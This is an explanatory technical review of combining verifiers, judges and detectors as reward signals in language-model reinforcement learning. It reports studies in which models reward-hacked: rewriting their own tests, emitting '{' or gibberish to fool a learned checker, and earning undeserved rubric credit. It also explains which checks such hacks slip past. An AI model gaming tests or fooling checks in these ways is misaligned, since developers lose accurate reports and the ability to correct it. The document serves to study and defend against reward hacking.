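If the developer removes truncated answers from both the average and the update, training improves only accuracy among finished answers. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, for an average reward of 0.30. If it shifts to finishing 30% with 70% of them right, the average reward over all answers falls to 0.21, but accuracy among finished answers rises from 50% to 70%. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which accuracy among finished answers rose while the truncated share grew and overall accuracy fell. The researchers considered this a form of reward hacking. Leaving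 truncated answers out of training showed no gain in accuracy when the model was tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified form of PPO, the policy maximizes its reward among the answers it finishes if neither it nor the network that predicts its average reward trains on truncated answers. In the paper's run with Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems, the share of truncated answers approached 100%.

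As a remedy, Zhou, Mang and colleagues dropped truncated answers from the policy's update but still used them in predicting the average. The GRPO equivalent is to keep them in the group's average with a reward of zero. In the first group above, this would lower the average from 0.33 to 0.25. The six remaining answers would then have a positive advantage on average (+0.19), so the updates would favor finishing. In the PPO run, their remedy was the most stable of the three versions they compared, though the reward still dropped sharply once.

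The same reasoning applies to flagged hacks. Wong and colleagues' screening leaves them out of the average reward as well as out of training, so it maximizes the reward among unflagged answers. Counting them as zero in the average, but still not training on them, would give the model some reason to avoid flags. It would also penalize wrongly flagged answers less directly than training on them with a reward of zero.

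### Discounting suspect answers by degree

A detector's score can also reduce an answer's reward gradually, without a threshold. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on LeetCode problems with the same rewards of 3 and 0.5, and let the models' programs rewrite the tests. To detect suspicious answers, they wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between the two sentences of each pair to get a "shortcut" direction. An answer's score (z) is how far its activations lie along that direction, in standard deviations from the group's average.

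The discount applies only to answers with z above zero. One version subtracts αz from the reward, and the other multiplies the reward by 1 − α × S(z), where α sets the strength and S is a curve that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Both change the reward before the algorithm computes the group's average, so suspect answers get a lower advantage. The table shows each version's effect on a hack with z = 1 and the share of Phi-4-mini's answers that were hacks after training.

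| Discount | Hack's reward | Hacks after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 99.9% |
| Multiply, α = 1 | 0.94 | 84.0% |
| Subtract, α = 2 | 1.50 | 64.8% |
| Multiply, α = 2 | −1.62 | 24.9% |

The last version is the only one that gives a hack less reward than an honest failure, which earns 0.5, and the only one that stopped most of the hacking. At that strength the multiplier is never positive, so the "discount" penalizes any suspect answer that passes.

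The method preserved most of the model's ability. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems after training with the strongest discount, compared with 15.2% after training without the loophole and 1.2% after training with no intervention. A plain penalty from a language-model judge stopped nearly as many hacks, leaving a hack rate of 31.6%, but the model solved only 8.1% of the problems.

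Scoring answers against their own group has two weaknesses. In a group with no hacks, some right answers still score above average, and the strongest discount takes away their whole reward or more. This did little visible harm when Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole. The model solved 15.0% of problems with the discount and 15.2% without it. In a group made up entirely of hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward.

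### Scarce honest reward makes hacking more likely

Wu and Tang found that models tried hacking and dropped it before it became dominant. In the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the rewritten versions. They then made honest attempts for about 15 steps, solved few of the problems, and went back to rewriting tests, this time successfully. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did go back.

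Wong and colleagues found a similar effect with three training sets of equal size. When the model could solve 20% of the problems at the start, all ten runs without a detector ended in hacking. When it could solve 49%, 60% of the runs did, and hacking began an average of 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the runs with easier problems made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

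The payoff comparison doesn't fully explain this, because without a detector a hack always earns at least as much reward as trying to solve the problem. But early hacks have less influence on easier problems, where more answers pass. By the advantage formula, a passing answer in a large group has an advantage of 2.0 when 20% of answers pass and 1.0 when 49% do. The update therefore reinforces an early hack half as strongly at the higher pass rate, which gives the model more time to improve at the real task.

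Easier problems differ from hard ones in other ways too, so Wu and Tang also directly varied how much reward honest answers could earn. They kept the easier problems but limited how many right answers could count in each update, from 50 down to 10 of the 256 answers sampled per step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Wrong rejections also reduce the number of right answers that earn a reward, so a strict stack may bring on hacking sooner if its checks miss the hack.

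## What have training runs with several checks found?

Most of the experiments described so far tested one check at a time, often with errors researchers had planted. A few training runs have combined two or more real checks. Most of their gains over a single check or a plain majority vote were between one and three points of average accuracy, and the gains depended heavily on how strongly the added check affected the reward.

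### Rescuing answers that the rules reject

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, first examined the answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based answer matcher. It rejected 226,000 of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a large collection of mathematics problems, and 38.5% of those were right. This is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not N. An answer counted as right only if two larger language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

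These rejections removed a lot of training signal. At one point early in training, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong in 50% of groups, while the larger models did so in only 35%. In the 15% of groups that make up the difference, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues then trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck rejected answers and reply only "True" or "False". TinyV and the original check form a parallel stack. The researchers trained two Qwen models with and without TinyV on 5,000 questions where Prime Verifier was known to reject right answers.

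| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. Without those questions, the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. However, Xu and colleagues graded the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier itself, so right answers that it can't read counted as wrong there too. This may have hidden part of the improvement.

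Huang and colleagues got a similar result from the parallel stack described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems, using Hugging Face's Math-Verify for the rules and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the second check. The best average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, on general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of right answers. The theory would suggest a larger gain there, because the rules had rejected more right answers that the second check could accept.

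The second check added 25.7% to training time in Huang and colleagues' run but only 6% in Xu and colleagues', though both used models of the same size. Much of the difference is probably due to the DeepSeek model writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while TinyV gives only the verdict. Xu and colleagues also built a version of TinyV that reasons first, but found it too slow to be practical.

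A developer could instead avoid questions whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions from another dataset, all with simple answers, and checked responses with the rules alone. The averages were 49.2% and 56.6%, both lower than with the same rules on the hard-to-check questions. Part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

### How a model hacked the rescuing check

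Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second check to improve it. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of right answers it accepted rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for the same model's answers eventually fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The model's best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely higher than training with the rules alone.

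The checkers' error rates before training did little to predict the problems that came later. On the main dataset, the precision of random guessing implies that about 7% of the answers the rules rejected were right. That figure and each checker's precision and recall imply that the original model accepted about 1.6% of the wrong answers it checked and the fine-tuned model about 2.0%.

Deliberate attacks fooled both the original checker and the fine-tuned version. The original accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols and 21% of gibberish answers, compared with 30% and 11% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the original's flaws. If so, the successful run is not evidence that the same stack of checks would be safe with a stronger model.

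The rules reject "{" every time, but this gives no protection in a parallel stack. Joining the same checks in series would have blocked the hack but defeated the purpose of the second check. The rules accepted almost no wrong answers, so a second check in series could have done little except take rewards away from right ones.

xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, was harder to fool. The version with 3 billion parameters accepted at most about 1% of answers in each of six representative types of attack. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify as the checker in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They argue that checkers that write out their reasoning are more vulnerable because text in an answer can steer that reasoning. TinyV also outputs only a verdict, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported.

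### A second check for groups in which every answer fails

A developer can give the second check less influence by using it only when the first provides no signal. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a rule-based check sets the rewards whenever it accepts some answers in a group and rejects others. If it rejects all of them, the rewards come from a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

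The method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares that sum with the group's average. A step therefore gains if good reasoning follows it. The process reward model can never reverse the rules' ranking of two answers, but when every answer to a question fails, it can determine what the model learns from that question. Before training, every answer from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed on 45.6% of the MATH questions.

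Agrawal and colleagues also trained that model using the same two checks in other ways. The averages below are calculated from their scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| How the checks set the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 24.8% |
| Process reward model only, one score per answer | 10.0% |
| Process reward model only, credit for each step | 21.7% |
| Rules, then one process score per answer if all fail | 26.7% |
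| Rules, then credit for each step if all fail | 27.8% |

Using the process reward model only for groups in which no answer passed the rules made a much larger difference than changing how it assigned credit. When the model set every reward, its scores rose while correctness stayed nearly flat, a sign of reward hacking. With the restriction, it stops rewarding a persuasive style as soon as any answer in the group passes the rules.

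The improvement over the rules is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative changes. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses only the rules, averaged 26.6%, so changing the algorithm produced more than half of the improvement.

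The fallback also solved few of the hardest problems. On questions that still earned no reward after a full pass of GRPO, correctness stayed close to zero with every method. But VeriGate's steps scored higher on a second process reward model that was not used in training, with its answers averaging 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the hacked model's.

### Requiring both a majority and a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a series stack to train a model without an answer key. The model samples eight answers to a problem, and the most common one becomes the candidate. Software then translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and searches for a proof. An answer earns the full reward only if it matches the candidate and the proof succeeds. Only the candidate needs a proof attempt, which limits the computation.

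The proof check had a precision of 84.5% and accepted 88.0% of right answers. A language-model judge had a precision of 75.9% and accepted 96.1%. If both were measured on the same answers, the proof check accepted about half as many wrong answers as the judge but rejected three times as many right ones (12% against 4%). A wrong answer with a formal proof can still be rewarded if the translation into Lean changes the meaning of the problem.

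When the proof fails, a plain series stack gives every answer in the group a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues compared this with a fallback that spreads rewards among the answers outside the majority. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks, including some for programming and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
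|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Language-model judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Majority and proof, otherwise zero | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Majority and proof, otherwise the fallback | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Answer key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

Adding the proof in series gained 0.8 points on average over the majority vote alone, and the fallback for groups without a proof added another 1.3. How those groups were handled therefore mattered at least as much as the proof requirement.

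The fallback rewards an answer for being common among the minority answers. Suppose five of the eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 20, and the software can't prove that 12 is right. By the paper's formula, each 15 gets an advantage of +1.20, the 20 gets −2.26 and each 12 gets −0.03. The update therefore favors 15, although nothing has confirmed it. If the three minority answers all differ, each gets +1.29 and each majority answer gets −0.77. The fallback prevents the model from settling on an unproved answer, but it will sometimes penalize right answers that the software failed to prove.

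Another result casts doubt on differences of this size. In a different version, the majority answer earned the reward even when its proof failed. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the proof then has no effect, so this is the same as rewarding the majority in every group. Yet the scores were 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points lower than for the majority vote alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reinforcement of false agreement, but an ordinary majority vote reinforces it too. Either the two setups differed in some other way, or results vary between runs by more than the gains in the table.

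### Checks on different parts of an answer

A series stack can have low rates of both errors if its parts test different things and each test is accurate. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built such a verifier in *GAIA2* for AI agents that work in a simulated phone, with tasks such as sending messages and updating a calendar. The agent may look things up freely, but every action that changes something must match a reference solution. All the required actions must be present, in an acceptable order and at the right time. A program compares exact details such as identifiers, and a language model judges only flexible content such as the wording of a message.

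On 450 runs labeled by hand, this verifier had a precision of 0.99 and accepted 95% of successful runs. A language model that judged whole runs had a precision of 0.53 and accepted 83% of successful runs. These figures, combined with how often each agreed with the human labels, imply that F was about 0.5% for the combined verifier and about a third for the language model. The combined verifier imposed more conditions but rejected fewer successful runs, because programs made most of the comparisons. These rates were measured on a fixed set of runs, not during training against the verifier.

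Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied a second check to the reasons behind a verdict. Their main verifier is a language model that reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They first trained it to match scores from human experts. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while describing a flaw that did not exist. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the rewards:

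reward = correct format × accuracy of the score × quality of the reasons

Multiplying graded scores works like an AND. If a verifier correctly scores a bad proof 0 but invents the reason, a quality score of 0 for its explanation reduces its whole reward to 0.

With the added check, the average quality of the reasons rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so part of the rise could come from reasons that it rates higher but that are no better. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Shao and colleagues do not report training the proof-writing model without the meta-verifier, so the meta-verifier's contribution to that score is unclear.

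They also used the meta-verifier to limit wrong rejections when labeling new proofs. The verifier analyzes each proof several times, and a reported flaw counts only if most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirm it. A proof gets full marks if no analysis produces a confirmed flaw. Without the confirmation step, if eight independent analyses each reported a nonexistent flaw in 5% of sound proofs, 34% of sound proofs would be rejected. If confirmation removed nine in ten of these false reports, 4% would be rejected. Shao and colleagues replaced human labeling with this procedure in their last two rounds of training and found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

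### Weighting votes instead of filtering them

When the added check is unreliable, requiring answers to pass it can be worse than treating its result as extra evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained models on test questions without using the answers. The ordinary version of this method samples 64 solutions to a question, takes the most common answer as correct and rewards the solutions that agree with it. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes it even more common.

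Liao and colleagues added a small language model that turns each solution into a Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, the solution is verified and gets more votes, usually five instead of one. Suppose 30 solutions share a wrong answer and 20 are right. If the check verifies a fifth of the wrong solutions and half of the right ones, the wrong answer gets 24 + 6 × 5 = 54 votes and the right answer wins with 10 + 10 × 5 = 60.

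Weighted voting beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks. Each model's average gain across the benchmarks was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest single gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Some of the individual gains were smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations, but all 15 comparisons would be unlikely to favor the same method by chance.

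The check achieved this with a precision of only 25% to 39%. Its other reported figures imply that it verified about half of the right solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.3.

If the extra votes increase without limit, only verified solutions count and the weighting becomes a filter. Every moderate weight generally beat ordinary voting, but the filter was less reliable and sometimes did harm. It can fail even when most solutions are right. Suppose 40 of the 64 solutions are right, but the language model can't turn their reasoning into working code and verifies none of them. Another 12 share a wrong answer, and the model verifies two of those by mistake. With a weight of five, the right answer still wins by 40 votes to 20, but the filter counts only the two mistakenly verified solutions, so the wrong answer becomes the label.

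Liao and colleagues also varied how solutions were checked. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a separate language model as the checker, its AIME score rose to 18.3% if the checker didn't run code and 20.8% if it did. When the model in training checked its own solutions with code, the score was 16.7%. The separate checker was better at programming, so mistakes shared by the solver and checker may not explain the lower score. With two other models, self-checking achieved most of the gain that the separate checker did.

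On logic puzzles, the language model translated solutions for Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true. Training raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, compared with 48.6% for ordinary voting. This gain is far larger than any on the mathematics benchmarks, perhaps because Z3 can test the whole solution once it is translated correctly.

In these runs, spending computation on checking worked better than spending it on more votes. The check added 26% to training time when both methods sampled 64 solutions. But weighted voting with 16 solutions took 61% less time than ordinary voting with 64 and scored higher on AIME, 20.0% against 15.8%.

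### Averaging the criteria in a rubric

Tasks such as medical advice often have no single right answer. Developers instead have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to that question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the model judges to be met. A series rule would require the response to meet every criterion. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of met criteria at random, a perfect response to a ten-item rubric would fail a series rule 40% of the time, but its average score would be 0.95. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of wrong rejections, but it also gives most of the reward to a response with one serious fault.

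Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics for medical and scientific questions. During training, one language model judged whether responses met the rubric criteria. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same responses, but its grades did not affect the reward. The experiment therefore tests how a single judge fails, but not how a panel performs as a reward.

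At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

| Training judge | Medical, undeserved share of new credit | Science, undeserved share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
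| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge's rewards kept rising after real progress had stopped. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

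About a third of the undeserved credits went to responses that met only some of a criterion's requirements when the judge should have required all of them. Splitting such criteria into separate items might help, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not report testing this. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Two language-model judges in series might therefore miss some of the same faults, though they could also make the same types of error on different responses.

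Using a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The trained model's responses still became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. On 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses while judges without it preferred the original model's. Adding more judges that use the same rubric would not fix this.

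Mahmoud and colleagues report the judges' error rates as shares of all criteria. In the medical domain, for example, GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives add up to its total disagreement with the panel. These rates therefore can't serve as F and N in the formulas for combining checks.

### The missing comparison between series and parallel

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers studies up to September 2026 and mentions no training run that tried the same checks both in series and in parallel, or that measured how often the combined checks made the same mistakes. It also says that methods for combining several judges' scores are untested in reinforcement learning. The table lists the studies that compared a reward with and without an added check.

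| Study | What the added check did | Gain in average score | Cost of the added check | Error rates reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Rescued rejected answers | 2.6 and 2.8 points | 6% overhead | Share of rejected answers that were right, but not the added check's F |
| Huang and colleagues | Rescued rejected answers | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time | Precision and recall |
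| Agrawal and colleagues | Scored groups in which every answer failed | 3.0 and 1.6 points | A 7-billion-parameter model run on failed groups | None in the main text |
| Chen and colleagues | Had to confirm the majority answer, with a fallback | 2.8, 0.9 and 2.5 points | One proof attempt per group | Precision and recall |
| Liao and colleagues | Added votes to verified solutions | 1.5 to 2.9 points | 26% more training time with 64 solutions | Accuracy, precision and recall |

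The gap exists partly because each team chose a rule to suit its main problem. Xu and colleagues had a first check that rejected too many right answers, so they added a second in parallel. Chen and colleagues had a majority vote that rewarded too many wrong answers, so they required a proof as well. In each case the opposite rule would have made the problem worse. As a result, the runs that use different rules also use different checks and tasks, so the gains in the table don't show whether series or parallel works better.

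The closest substitutes are experiments that kept the checks fixed and changed only how much influence the less reliable one had. Agrawal and colleagues' process reward model hurt training when it set every reward but helped when it scored only failed groups. Liao and colleagues' code check helped when it supplied extra votes but was unreliable as a filter. Both results favor limiting a noisy check's influence, but they come from math problems and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Neither study reports how the two checks' errors overlapped, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from the added check's own error rate and how much from mistakes it shared with the first.

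## How can a stack be measured, and how strict should it be?

A developer needs both checks' verdicts on the same answers to measure how often the checks make the same mistakes. A series stack that stops at the first rejection runs its second check only on answers that the first accepted, so the training logs show the second check's error rates for those answers alone.

### The trap in a stack's own logs

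Suppose A and B are two of the example checks, each with an F of 0.20, and both accept the 5% of wrong answers in the blind spot. The table shows what happens to 1,000 wrong answers.

| Wrong answers | Number | B accepts | B's wrong acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 200 | 74 | 37% |
| A rejects | 800 | 126 | 16% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The logs contain only the first row, so B looks almost twice as lenient as A, though the two are equally good. The 37% is the right figure for calculating the stack's F, which is 0.20 × 0.37 = 0.074, but a developer can't use it to predict how B would perform alone, in parallel or in a vote. It also can't be compared with the F of a possible replacement that was tested on all wrong answers.

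Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, analyzed the reverse of this problem in cancer screening, where the second test runs only on people whose first test was negative. They based their model on a trial that gave MRI scans to women after a clear mammogram. In their example, the first test detects 69% of cancers, the second detects 86%, and both miss 9%. The second test therefore detects 71% of the cancers that the first one misses (22 of 31 percentage points).

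A second bias, called differential verification bias, pushes the measured figure up. Doctors confirm a cancer by biopsy, which they normally do only after a positive test. Ringham and colleagues assume that elective surgery reveals a tenth of the cancers that both tests miss, and that the study counts the rest as healthy. Under those assumptions, the second test would appear to detect 96% of cancers, which is higher than either true figure.

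Gabor and colleagues counted every unflagged solution as clean, so their tests of hack detectors are open to the same bias. Incomplete confirmation can even make the worse of two tests look better. In an example from *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* (Glueck, Lamb and colleagues, 2009), the second test correctly flagged 43 people with the disease, but only 23 of them had the examination that could confirm it. Everyone the first test flagged had the examination, so the first test scored higher even though the second was better.

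A developer can avoid this problem by running every check on a random sample of all rollouts, including those that the first check rejects, and labeling each answer without seeing the checks' verdicts. Suppose the developer labels 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, and the stack is three example checks with the blind spot. The estimate of F would be about 5.4%, with a 95% interval from roughly 4% to 7%, which rules out the 0.8% expected if the checks erred independently. The estimate of N rests on only 200 right answers, so its interval is wider, from about 9% to 19%. The developer can also use the same verdicts to calculate the error rates of every other way to combine these checks.

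The developer can label fewer answers by sampling some more heavily than others and correcting for it. This stack accepts about 214 of the 1,000 answers. The developer could label all of those and a random quarter of the rest, then count each answer from that quarter four times. This takes about 410 labels and gives almost as good an estimate of F, but the estimate of N would depend on about seven rejected right answers.

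### When hacks gain on right answers

These labels are expensive, so a developer might hope to find missed hacks in the data that training already produces. Moya and colleagues studied how hacks spread and what developers can learn from those data. They assume exact, very small updates and a check that never rejects a right answer, so every answer is either right, a hack, or rejected. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks, or 1 minus precision.

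Their condition for the hacked share to grow compares three directions in the space of the model's parameters. Let g, h and w be the directions that most quickly raise the log-probability of right answers, hacks and rejected answers. If a is the share of answers that the check accepts and s is the hacked share, then

growth rate of ln(hacks / right answers) = a(1 − a) × [(h − g)·(g − w) + s × |h − g|²]

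The hacked share grows when the expression in square brackets is positive. The first term, called leakage, can have either sign. It is positive if the change that favors right answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over right answers. For example, if right answers are tidier than rejected ones and hacks are tidier still, an update towards tidiness helps the hacks most. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It increases with the hacked share because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers.

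In the simplest case, one question has one answer of each kind, and each answer has its own parameter. Under the condition, hacks then gain on right answers exactly when hacks are already more common. In the KL formula used earlier, by contrast, hacks and right answers that earn the same reward keep their starting ratio. Small updates without a KL penalty don't preserve that ratio, so an early lead can grow.

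Accuracy can rise even as the hacked share rises. If acceptance climbs from 40% to 80% while the hacked share goes from 10% to 30%, the share of right answers still rises from 36% to 56%. In simulations that began with two thirds of answers accepted, accuracy rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. When Moya and colleagues then held the initial share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers, accuracy fell early, fell late or didn't fall at all. Two stacks that start with the same error rates can therefore lead to different results because of the answers they reject.

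### Why the training record can't reveal missed hacks

The training record contains every question, answer, verdict, parameter value and gradient. Moya and colleagues proved three limits on what anyone can learn from it, all by comparing two hypothetical worlds.

Every accepted answer is right in the first world, while some are hacks in the second. The check returns the same verdicts in both, so the model samples the same answers, makes the same updates and leaves the same record. An alarm that depends only on the record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds, which means its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

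Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help to find them. Suppose the accepted answers include both hacks and right answers, and swap the two labels on every accepted answer. The record again stays the same, so any guess about a particular answer is correct under one labeling and wrong under the other. For the same reason, no correction that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks. If it makes hacks rarer under one labeling, it makes right answers rarer under the other. This applies to KL penalties and other limits on how far the model may move.

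The argument also applies to a stack of checks, even if the record includes each check's verdict, because changing the labels doesn't change any of those verdicts. The proofs show only that no method based on the record alone works in every case, so a developer can still catch hacks by using outside knowledge. For example, someone who knows that a program shouldn't rewrite its own tests can rule out every possibility in which such programs count as right.

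Assuming that the check never rejects a right answer matters less for these limits than for the analysis of how to fix the problem. Allowing wrong rejections adds possible situations without removing any, so the limits still hold. But accuracy then includes right answers that the check rejects, and these can disappear in training. If they fall from 10% of all answers to 2% while accepted right answers rise from 30% to 35%, accuracy drops from 40% to 37%, even if hacks also become rarer. Three example checks in series reject 14% of right answers, so a developer with a strict stack can't ignore this effect.

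### What audits add

An audit determines whether an accepted answer is right. Moya and colleagues use audited hacks to estimate which change to the model's parameters would make hacks more likely, then adjust the parameters in the opposite direction. One version of this correction first removes the part that would lower the acceptance rate. They prove that this version makes hacks rarer and right answers more common if the audits cover all the hacks and the correction outweighs the effect of the reward.

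They tested both versions on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the check covered only the last two of the twelve output digits. Every question came with a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. The table gives results on test questions after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five random seeds.

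| Training | Right | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the acceptance-preserving correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| The same, with a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with the simpler correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| The same, with a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took 72 labels per run with the acceptance-preserving correction, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. That correction worked sooner than the simpler one: after five rounds, 85.0% of answers were correct, compared with 65.6%. Its final accuracy was no higher.

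A few dozen labels were enough here partly because there was one obvious trick, and it appeared many times in a random quarter of accepted answers. A rare hack would need far more audits. The sample also has to be random. In a simulation that always audited the same answers, hacks outside that set stayed common when the set was small.

### Tests with answers that are known in advance

A developer can find some errors without labeling any of the model's answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers to math problems in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end. If a check rejects a rewritten answer, the rejection is provably wrong. The method needs no human judgment and no GPU. Xin scored each check only on forms of answer it is supposed to handle.

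| Check | Gave a verdict | Accepted the rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules from DeepSeek-Math | 100% | 95.2% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 100% | 53.8% |

The two versions of Math-Verify disagreed on about half of the rewritten answers, so reporting only the software's name leaves out much of what determines N. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the default settings. All the failures of the check in the second row were crashes, not rejections. If a crash earns no reward, it adds to N just as a rejection does, but it needs a different fix.

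Xin calls the resulting error rate a lower bound on N, because real answers also fail for reasons that the rewrites don't cover. That holds only if the tested forms are about as common in the model's answers as in the tests. Math-Verify's default settings rejected 37% of the answers with altered spaces or punctuation. If only 2% of the model's right answers have such spacing or punctuation, this fault adds about 0.7 percentage points to N. The tests are most useful for finding faults, and a developer still needs a sample of real answers to estimate how much each fault adds to N.

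The opposite test changes the meaning of a right answer, so that accepting the altered answer is provably wrong. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, three of the checks rejected all the altered answers. The check that compares numbers rejected them when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upwards, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. Its average F on this test was 16%, but its errors follow a simple rule that a model could learn.

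Known wrong answers can also show which rules in a stack catch errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports F after each new rule in a check for JSON tool calls, a structured format in which models request actions from software. F was 87% with only a check of the field names, 75% after adding a check of the tool's name, and 37% after adding a check of the argument values. Further rules brought it to zero. In the mathematics check, one rule left F unchanged at 23.3%. A developer might drop that rule to avoid its wrong rejections, but the result depends on the order of the rules, since an earlier rule may already have caught the same answers.

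### Measuring again as the model changes

All these figures go out of date. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates can drift as the model changes, and J then describes only the current direction of learning. In the runs with planted errors described earlier, F rose from a low value to almost 1 within about 50 steps, so a developer who measured only before and after training would have seen the change too late to stop it.

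Plesner and colleagues tracked two language-model judges throughout training on short programming exercises. The judges predicted whether each program would pass its tests, while the researchers ran the real tests in the background. The trained model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the results that should pass, so a high T didn't prevent the decline.

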